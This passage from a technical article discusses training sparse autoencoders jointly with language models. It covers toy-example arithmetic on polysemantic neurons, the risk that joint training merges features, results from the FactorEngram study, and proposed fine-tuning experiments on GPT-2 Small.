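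Lai assumes that better SAE scores mean a more interpretable model, but notes that the assumption could fail if the model combined several true features into one SAE feature. Lai saw no sign of this when working with the features. A blind test like the one Bricken and colleagues ran on features and neurons would be stronger evidence.

### Can a sparse model still be polysemantic?

The worry about combined features has a precedent. Before they turned to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by making their activations sparse. The neurons were still polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition.

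They explain the result with a small example. A dataset has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. On the other three quarters of the data it has to guess among three tokens, and its average loss is

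$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 .$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model is always left with two equally likely tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions than a monosemantic one. An on-off neuron carries the most information when it is on half the time, and a neuron for a single rare feature is on far less often.

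The outcome depends on the loss. Suppose the model instead outputs a vector whose target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and training minimises the squared error. With a neuron for A alone, the best guess when the token isn't A is one third for each of the other three, with an error of $\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The error on A is zero, so the average is $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.5$. With a neuron for A and B, the error is always $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5$. Minimising squared error therefore doesn't favour the polysemantic neuron here. Bricken and colleagues give this as a reason an SAE can avoid the problem even though a language model can't.

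Joint training combines the two losses, and whether the objection applies depends on where the SAE sits. If the SAE is inserted into the model, all the information has to pass through its features, and the prediction loss trains them directly, as it does the neuron in the example. When there are too few features for everything the model needs to predict, a feature that covers both A and B can reduce the prediction loss more than one that covers A alone. The same might happen in small end-to-end SAEs, since their loss also depends on predictions.

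The objection is weaker when the SAE is beside the model. The model's neurons can stay polysemantic, because only the SAE's features have to be interpretable, and squared error still trains those. But the model can now change the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Suppose features A and B never occur together, are equally common, and have strength 2 and perpendicular directions, while the dictionary has room for only one of them. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average SAE loss on their tokens is about $(0.20 + 4)/2 = 2.10$. If the model gives both the same direction, one SAE feature can reconstruct both, and the loss drops to 0.20.

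Merging A and B raises the model's prediction loss by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, a maximum reached when nothing else distinguishes them. Merging therefore lowers the joint loss once $\alpha$ exceeds $0.69/1.90 \approx 0.36$, or at a smaller $\alpha$ if A and B lead to similar predictions. The SAE would then have an excellent reconstruction but a polysemantic feature. A larger dictionary makes merging less beneficial because it has room for both features, and when $\alpha$ is small, the increase in prediction loss outweighs the benefit.

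This makes interpretability harder to judge than with a fixed model. An ordinary SAE can also merge A and B, but the model still represents them separately, and a larger dictionary can recover the difference. After joint training, the activations may no longer contain that difference.

### MLP layers and larger models

Chen and colleagues noted in 2025 that training SAEs and models together had worked only in toy settings. Lai's experiment fits that description. It uses the residual stream, so it doesn't test what happens to an MLP layer's hidden vector.

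*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an L1-penalised dictionary together with much larger transformers, with 340 million and 1 billion parameters, but uses the dictionary to give them a memory. The memory looks up the last one, two or three tokens in a table and retrieves a list of coefficients, one for each vector in the shared dictionary. The model's current state scales each coefficient up or down according to context, and the weighted sum of the dictionary vectors is added to the residual stream. The training loss is the prediction loss plus 0.001 times the L1 norm of the coefficients.

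Yang and colleagues trained the models from scratch on 30 billion and 120 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the memory reduced the smaller model's perplexity from 23.19 to 21.29, but the larger model's stayed at 15.57. Both models became better at finding a detail in a long text.

So a sparse dictionary can train alongside a language model of this size without preventing the model from learning. But the experiment avoids much of the difficulty of joint training because the dictionary has no activations to reconstruct. The evaluation also measures performance rather than whether the dictionary vectors are interpretable. The L1 penalty has the familiar flaw that rescaling can lower it without making the coefficients sparser. A later matrix projects the memory's output to the width of the residual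 stream, so dividing the coefficients by 10 and multiplying that matrix by 10 cuts the penalty to a tenth and leaves every prediction unchanged.

Joint training also adds a great deal of computation, so Lai expects it to be worthwhile only for people who care about interpretability above all. Other attempts to build interpretability into the model face the same problem. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models whose circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. But these models have to be trained from scratch, which takes so much computation that the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model directly.

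Fine-tuning would take less compute, and Lai proposes trying it on GPT-2 Small. Lai considers the method of Chen and colleagues more practical, but thinks the field still needs a way for the SAE and the model to inform each other without freezing either. For an MLP layer, researchers could start with a trained model and a trained SAE, then update both with a small $\alpha$. Besides the two losses, they should record the size of each neuron's activations and outgoing weights, the number of live features, and how well the model predicts rare kinds of text. Training a new SAE on the updated model's activations, and scoring its features blind against those from the original model, would show whether the activations had become easier to interpret or only easier to reconstruct.
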